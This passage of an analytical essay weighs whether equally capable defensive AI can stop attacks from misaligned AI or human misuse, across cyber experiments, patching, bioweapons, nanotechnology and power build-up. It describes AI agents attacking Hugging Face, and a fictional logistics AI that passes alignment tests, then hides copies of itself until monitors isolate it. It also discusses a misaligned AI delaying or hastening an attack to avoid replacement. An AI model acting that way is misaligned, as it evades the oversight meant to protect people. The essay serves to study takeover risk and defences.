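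The weaker model captured no flags when it attacked the simpler networks of six and 30 machines, but it defended them as well as Opus 4.6 did. If routine defence takes less skill than attack, the aligned side could be somewhat less capable than the attacker and still hold it off. On the company network, however, the weaker model used poor judgement despite the defender's advantage in information. It locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

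Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose software ran the agents in both studies. The studies support only the limited conclusion that a defender who knows the network and controls all of it can often hold off an equally capable attacker. They do not support a general rule that attackers beat equally capable defenders, and they do not show that a defender can reliably keep an ordinary business running during an attack.

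A system's owner can also attack it first. In *RvB* (2026), one agent looks for ways to break in and reports them to a second agent running on the same model. The second agent repairs the code and has up to three more tries if the first repair fails. An outside attacker doesn't get this cooperation from the defender.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' AI systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on projects based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A team scored points for an input that proved a flaw existed, and about three times as many for a patch that fixed it without damaging the program. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the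 flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes and cost about $152 per task.

Nobody was attacking the systems, so the final measured only defensive work. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as it works out how to exploit it, but a defender that finds the same flaw still has to patch it. In the final, the teams' systems found 11 flaws that none of them could fix. An attacker with the same tools could have found those flaws too, and the defenders would have had no patch.

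It is also harder to tell whether a patch is right than whether a break-in has worked. An attacker usually finds out at once if a method fails, but a defender may not learn that a patch is bad until somebody breaks in. For *SoK*, their analysis of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with proof that each flaw existed. Many of the resulting patches passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected 38 percent of the passing patches from one agent and 46 percent from the other. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among the competing teams, the share of correct patches ranged from 23 to 100 percent.

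The competition also offers a little evidence on whether different tools find the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard tool that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Comparing the totals suggests that the teams had found 32 of those 34, slightly more than the 29 expected if the discoveries were independent. The overlap is unsurprising because the teams used similar tools, but attackers use them too. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the teams also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 12 of them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found another 83 in real software by the following March.

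The UK AI Security Institute has tested the attacker's side more thoroughly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports the institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The model solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, it finished all the steps in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

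Nobody was defending the institute's networks, so the results show how far an AI can get against a company that isn't watching its network, as may be true of many real companies. They are not evidence about a contest between equals. Opus 4.6 also did very well on the undefended practice networks of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, but it did far worse on most of them once another copy of it was defending the whole network.

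### From a patch to a patched machine

Suppose an attacker and a defender find the same flaw at the same moment, and the defender writes a perfect patch within the hour. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker gains nothing, because a flaw both sides know about isn't a zero-day. In practice, the patch protects only machines where someone has installed it.

As an illustration, suppose that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. The share still open after *t* days is then

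2^(−*t*/30).

Half the machines are still vulnerable after a month, an eighth after three months and 1 percent after about 200 days. If a million machines had the flaw, the attacker could still choose from 500,000 after a month. Writing the patch faster would hardly change this, but if owners installed it on half the remaining machines every day, fewer than 1 percent would be vulnerable after a week.

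Delays begin before a patch exists. Mosk cites a 2026 study by Jibunoh and colleagues of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. After someone detected an attack, the median wait for a patch was 9 days, and the mean was 34 because some flaws stayed unpatched for a very long time. Owners then take more time to install the patch. In 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers about two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used.

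Publishing a patch can help attackers at first because it shows them where the flaw was. Mosk cites research which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public. An owner who is slow to install patches may therefore be in more danger after a defender finds the flaw than before.

AI could shorten most of these delays by testing updates and installing them overnight. But a hospital may not want to restart its machines during the day, some old equipment no longer receives updates, and the law often lets only the owner make the repair. If equal AIs find a flaw for both sides at the same time, the attacker can exploit it without anyone's permission for as long as owners are still installing the patch. The danger is smaller when the flaw is in a service that one company runs on its own servers, because the company can repair it for every customer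 at once.

### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use their models' strongest hacking abilities. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Mythos Preview to search their own and open-source software for flaws. It extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. Both companies restrict dangerous hacking requests in their public models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

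These decisions suggest that both developers expect attackers to benefit more at first if everyone gets the same AI at the same time. The evidence is indirect, because a company may also want to avoid blame, lawsuits or new regulation. Giving defenders a head start also doesn't imply that attackers will always have the advantage. It makes most sense for someone who roughly accepts the predictions of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and hopes to get defenders past the dangerous middle of the table before attackers arrive.

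Mosk compared software companies that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies that did not. Relative to the others, the companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws, so the extra discoveries did not overwhelm the people who write patches, at least for the flaws that became public. Anthropic reported that its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed.

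The number of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month did not change, but the companies disclosed far more flaws, so the share exploited fell by 0.9 percentage points, from about 1.4 percent. For example, if a company goes from disclosing 1,000 flaws to disclosing 2,800, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls from 1.4 percent to 0.5 percent. Mosk's result does show that disclosing far more flaws did not lead to more exploitation, which had been a reasonable worry. He thinks defenders were finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. If so, the number of exploited flaws might fall later.

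The defenders in Glasswing had better AI than almost anyone who might attack them, so it did not test attack and defense between equal AIs. In one US government test of how well models exploit flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 38 and 41. Mosk also could not see when users installed the patches, and the Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules.

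Independent researchers who are paid for finding flaws had no access to Mythos Preview. He found that after the launch, those who had worked only on the participating companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They stayed in business by moving to code that the model had not searched. Attackers could do the same, so protecting the largest companies first may leave smaller ones more exposed, as the argument from adverse selection predicts.

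The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts. The leading Chinese open-weight models are an estimated four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the companies found and patched every flaw on the first day, and owners again patched half the remaining machines every 30 days, about 6 percent of machines would still be vulnerable after four months and fewer than 1 percent after seven. If owners installed patches faster, the length of the lead would matter less. Using such a lead is a much smaller step than a pivotal act and fits Christiano's plan to make computers hard to hack, but it requires careful developers to be ahead.

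### Nine days to find the attacker

Defenders also have to work out who is attacking them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so it had detected it within five days of the start. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI found that its agents were likely responsible and moved to contain them on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

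This should have been an unusually easy case, because the agents ran on their developer's own systems and the developer had strong reasons to look for them. An escaped AI on rented or stolen machines would be harder to trace. Nine days is quick for a police investigation but very slow compared with an AI that can take over a network in four hours, and a threat to retaliate is of little use until the defender knows who attacked. Such delays may be avoidable. The AI defender in the practice network, which had access to every machine and had been watching for an attack from the start, contained its attacker in under an hour.

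### When there is no second round

Hugging Face survived being attacked, and other companies could learn from what happened. Software security largely depends on this kind of learning. After somebody is attacked, researchers study the attack and everyone else installs the patch, which would be impossible if the attack killed everyone.

Success rates from experiments are a poor guide to such a case. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attacks, a defender must block each one with a probability of about 99.99 percent. Even a record of 30,000 attacks without a failure would only just support the claim that a defence is this good, because a defence with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of blocking that many. The complete defences in the 2026 experiments came from a handful of sessions.

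Defenders in software also have options that defenders elsewhere lack. They can rewrite a system under attack, restore it from a copy or disconnect it for a day, as the AI defenders effectively did when they made all their servers unreachable. People can't redesign the human body overnight or cut off a city's air. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that their pattern applies to missile defence, because defenders may never be able to stop every missile, however much they invest.

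*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that once AI for some task is about as good as it can get, nobody can rely on having a better system, so safety depends on whether the ability itself favours attack. In the paper's example, even a very capable AI for predicting the behaviour of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it.

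Software defense can still stop an AI that has to grow before it can kill anyone, and the experiments give some support to Christiano's hope that equally capable defenders can keep such an AI out of other people's machines. The experiments are much less reassuring about an attacker who already has a laboratory and doesn't need to break into any machines.

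## Whether some route to killing everyone cannot be blocked

Bensinger's argument requires only one route to extinction that defenders with equally good AI cannot block. Tyre added that an attacker must also be able to prepare it with few resources or quietly. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin rated the main areas of conflict. They thought that biology strongly favours attack, software moderately favours it, and the balance in physical defence depends on the context, but they described these ratings as speculative. Herd commented that the post, which Barten and Martin had written partly with AI, was "pretty long and vague relative to the actual ideas and claims".

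Even precise ratings would not settle whether some route to killing everyone cannot be blocked, because an attack that kills ten million people has beaten the defence by any ordinary standard but still leaves almost everyone alive.

### RAND's three routes

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, looked for attacks that would meet the stricter standard. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not examine nanotechnology.

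The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

Disease came closer to being a way to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to kill all but about one person in a million. The team thought a combination of diseases could probably come near this, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. They could neither show that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

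The third route was to heat the Earth with industrial gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would leave people nowhere to live. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers accepted this as a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

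Defenders would have to stop this attack before the gases were released, since they stay in the air for centuries. But preparing the attack secretly would be very hard. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned industrial gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. If an attacker made 300 million tonnes of gas over ten years and a thousandth of it leaked, that would add 30,000 tonnes a year to the air, more than twice the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Scientists would have a good chance of detecting the leak if they were measuring that gas.

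Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The fourth is a serious obstacle for an AI trying to survive, because its computers would soon shut down if a plague killed the staff of power stations. It would have to build robots and factories first, which takes time and is hard to hide. An AI indifferent to its own survival could attack sooner, but would then struggle to hunt down the survivors.

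### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, which also published Barten and Martin's ratings, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control this way could kill the remaining people later by any method. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to RAND's three routes. One reader thought the first step should have been to describe another route.

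If an AI only needs to force a surrender, nuclear weapons matter much more than RAND's conclusion suggests. In his comments on Barten and Martin's post, Herd called them "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head" and the biggest risk he saw. The AI would need to control some of the weapons or deceive the people who do. Defenders can't reliably stop missiles in flight, and retaliation is useless if the AI has launched another country's missiles. So they have to prevent a launch by keeping AI out of launch decisions and requiring several people to approve one.

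*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a later RAND paper that recommends such chains of people for protecting critical systems. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each guard, independently of the others, and five guards must agree to grant access. The AI then has a one in 100,000 chance of getting into any one site, but about a 10 percent chance of getting into at least one if it can try 10,000. The post supports the idea but says society probably could not guard everything an AI could turn into a weapon, including water supplies and self-driving cars. If aligned AI were equally capable, each guard could also ask one whether to believe the request. That should make persuasion harder, but guards offer no protection against a weapon that nobody has invented yet.

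### Engineered disease

Disease is the strongest candidate for an attack that can't be blocked, because it spreads by itself. An attacker needs biological knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the disease, but not a large factory that a satellite could see. Threats of retaliation will not deter someone who wants to die with everyone else, or an AI that disease can't harm.

Defenders still have several ways to block an outbreak. Let *R* be the average number of people whom each infected person infects when nobody takes precautions. If masks, air filters and isolation prevent a fraction *e* of those infections, the outbreak shrinks when

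*R* × (1 − *e*) < 1.

Precautions that prevent 80 percent of infections will therefore stop a disease with an *R* below 5, even if nobody has identified the disease or made a vaccine. Stopping a disease as contagious as measles, with an *R* of about 15, would require preventing more than 93 percent. This calculation covers only spread between people, so defenders would need other measures against a disease that also spread through animals or that the attacker kept releasing.

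Timing is a bigger obstacle than cost. At an assumed $30 each, reusable respirators for eight billion people would cost $240 billion, roughly a fifth of 1 percent of the world's yearly output. But governments would have to buy and distribute them before an attack that might never come. They would also need systems that detect an outbreak before hospitals fill up, such as routine genetic testing of wastewater. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, so even a short delay in producing a vaccine would allow many more infections.

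Governments can also make the materials harder to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Suppliers often screen orders against known dangerous sequences, but the review warns that AI could produce designs different enough to escape detection. Defenders with equally good AI could try to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does, but this would protect people only if nearly every supplier screened orders this way.

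The review also considers mirror life, organisms that would be built from mirror images of natural biological molecules. Scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise them. If so, mirror life could be very hard to stop once released, and the best defence would be for nobody to make it. But nobody has built a mirror organism yet, and doing so would probably take a long research programme, so mirror life would meet Tyre's requirement that preparation take few resources only if AI made that research much easier.

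So equally capable aligned AI gives defenders the means to block many outbreaks, but doesn't ensure that they will have the equipment in place. An attacker who can choose when to strike has an advantage over a society that hasn't prepared.

### What AI adds in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on whether AI helps with the practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent).

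With so few successes, this is weak evidence that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial with completion rates this low would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting that. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent of the other group, and got further through most stages of the work. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because novices learn manual techniques better by watching someone perform them.

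A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the researchers supplied, but might have better AI, more experience or automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares cite a 2026 study in which, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also cite a later analysis of the laboratory evidence, whose authors think people overstate the importance of hands-on skill.

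Developers report more worrying abilities in stronger models. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic put Mythos 5 at CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

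Outsiders have little evidence to check these judgements against. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the September verdict, notes that the verdict depends on tests that take a lot of human work, and that the newest automated test for CB-2 known to the reviewers dated from May. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's model or a rival one to plan an attack on paper. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the evidence is too weak to support this because the sample was small and included a significant outlier.

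The laboratory trial and the system cards mostly measure how much present models help people, so they can't establish what a superhuman AI could do. Such an AI might direct skilled workers who did not know its purpose, or run an automated laboratory itself. It might also fail for reasons these tests don't detect. According to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experimental confirmation that it works. The trial and the system cards also don't measure how much an equally capable AI would help people stop an outbreak.

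### Self-replicating machines

Yudkowsky's best-known example needs abilities far beyond those in the system cards. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagines a superintelligence that designs molecules, orders them from commercial laboratories, and persuades someone who doesn't know they are working for an AI to combine them. The molecules form a tiny factory that makes better machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He considers this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since a superintelligence might think of something better.

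Biology gives Yudkowsky some support. Bacteria are microscopic machines that copy themselves, so physics allows such machines, and evolution did not necessarily find the best designs. Critics doubt that an AI could go from a design to a working machine without many experiments. Yudkowsky thinks a much greater intelligence could learn far more from existing data and from each test. The number of experiments needed strongly affects how much warning there would be. If each round of experiments takes a week, an attacker who needs 100 rounds takes about two years and may leave many traces, while one who needs five rounds takes five weeks.

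AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is some evidence for each side. It replaced a lot of slow laboratory work, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But its developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had found by experiment, and no comparable archive exists for machines unlike anything in nature.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that machines could not place atoms individually because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines, answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that enzymes already assemble molecules without them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would work. The dispute therefore leaves open the possibility of molecular manufacturing,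 but gives little reason to be confident in a particular design or date.

Heat might limit the machines too. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that machines turning the world's living matter into copies of themselves would need about 20 months to do so without noticeably warming the planet. Faster machines would produce enough heat to be detected. But this limit offers little protection against Yudkowsky's version. If a milligram of machines could kill a person, eight tonnes could kill everybody, and making eight tonnes would not noticeably warm the planet.

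Defenders with equally capable AI could design the same machines, and others to find and destroy them. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discuss an "active shield", a network of defensive systems already in place everywhere that would react to hostile machines. They expect that people will be able to simulate such technology well before anyone can build it, which could give the world time to design a shield openly and deploy it everywhere at once.

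Peterson and colleagues doubt that people would use the time well. Each side would fear that another might be ready first, so it might attack even if it didn't want a war. They see no simple answer to this. Their shield would also have what they call an effective monopoly of force, so deploying it would resemble a pivotal act in the broad sense, though many parties would carry it out together. Parity might therefore make the defence possible, but somebody might still urgently need to install it first. Christiano would expect earlier AI systems to have done much of that work already.

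### A slow build-up of power

An AI could also gather enough factories, robots and weapons to win an ordinary war. In one of Barten and Martin's scenarios, an AI makes itself indispensable to the economy and perhaps to the armed forces, directs the building of automated factories, and attacks only when it expects to win quickly. The AI would need energy, minerals, chips and probably years of preparation.

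This is the easiest candidate to defend against at parity. Inspectors can compare a company's electricity use with its declared output, customs officers can track shipments of machinery, and the majority can build up its own forces in response. The attacker has to move first, and defenders can act while it is still weak. Retaliation is also more useful than against a plague, because the attacker has factories to lose.

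An AI doesn't need secrecy if people trust it and give it the factories. Barten and Martin imagine a logistics AI that passes its alignment tests and then hides copies of itself in neighbouring systems. Independent monitors notice unusual network traffic and computing use, and people isolate the AI before it can do more. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such monitoring would work, but it illustrates why somebody other than the AI's owner should run the monitors. Even an AI that succeeded this way would do so because people misplaced their trust, rather than because it had a weapon that nobody could block.

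### Bostrom's easy nukes

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a terrible weapon.

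He illustrates it with "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had discovered that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not ban such common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use the weapon, a city of eight million would contain about eight of them. The danger would come from the number of possible attackers, and retaliation would do little to deter those willing to die.

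One remedy Bostrom considers is preventive policing good enough to stop almost everyone from carrying out such an attack. In its extreme form, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers intervene. He doesn't recommend this outright, and he acknowledges that such surveillance could support a tyranny. The main attraction of preventive policing is that it could work against a weapon that nobody can block once an attacker has it.

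Bostrom's urn metaphor makes the danger of a new invention look less dependent on earlier inventions than it is. A vaccine or a better sensor can turn what would have been a black ball into a manageable problem, as Christiano expects. Bostrom also counts the death of 15 percent of the world's people as devastation, though that is far from extinction. Easily made nuclear weapons could destroy most cities without killing everyone, so his hypothesis could be true even if Bensinger's premise were false.

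Peterson and colleagues think top-down surveillance tends to lead to abuse. They also worry that it may not work, since the illegal drug trade has survived decades of enforcement. They prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that reveal information to people only when it meets criteria agreed in advance. Their example is Thinthread, a US National Security Agency programme that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 2001 attacks. AI could make this kind of filtering much cheaper, but whoever controlled the criteria could still abuse it.

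### The comparison with terrorists

Christiano replied to Bensinger that terrorists haven't found a way to kill everyone either. The comparison is useful because some have tried to kill on a very large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had money and trained scientists but could not make its weapons work well. Its attempts at biological attacks failed, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

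The fact that no attempt to kill everyone has succeeded proves little by itself, because nobody would be alive to record it if one had. Smaller attacks are better evidence. The deadliest terrorist attack in modern history, in September 2001, killed about 3,000 people. If terrorists had been nearly able to kill billions, some attacks would probably have killed hundreds of thousands. The record therefore supports Christiano's view that the danger from terrorists has so far been low.

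He expects their ability to rise gradually, but a gradual rise can still leave little time to respond. Suppose that one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could, that 10,000 people have the necessary ability, and that this number grows tenfold every two years. If motive and ability are independent, the chance that somebody has both changes as follows:

| Year | People with the ability | Chance that at least one would use it |
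|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 1 million | 10% |
| 6 | 10 million | 63% |

The danger goes from slight to overwhelming in four years without any sudden change in the technology. The outcome depends on whether better defences raise the level of ability an attacker needs at least as fast as AI spreads that ability. Christiano can point out that less capable attackers would probably attack first and fail to kill everyone, giving governments a reason to buy protective equipment and restrict materials.

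A misaligned AI is less likely to give those warnings. If it expects to become stronger, it has a reason to wait until it can win, although it may attack early if it expects its developers to replace it. Unlike a terrorist, it may also have a million copies that all share its aim. Christiano's comparison therefore works better for people who misuse aligned AI than for misaligned systems.
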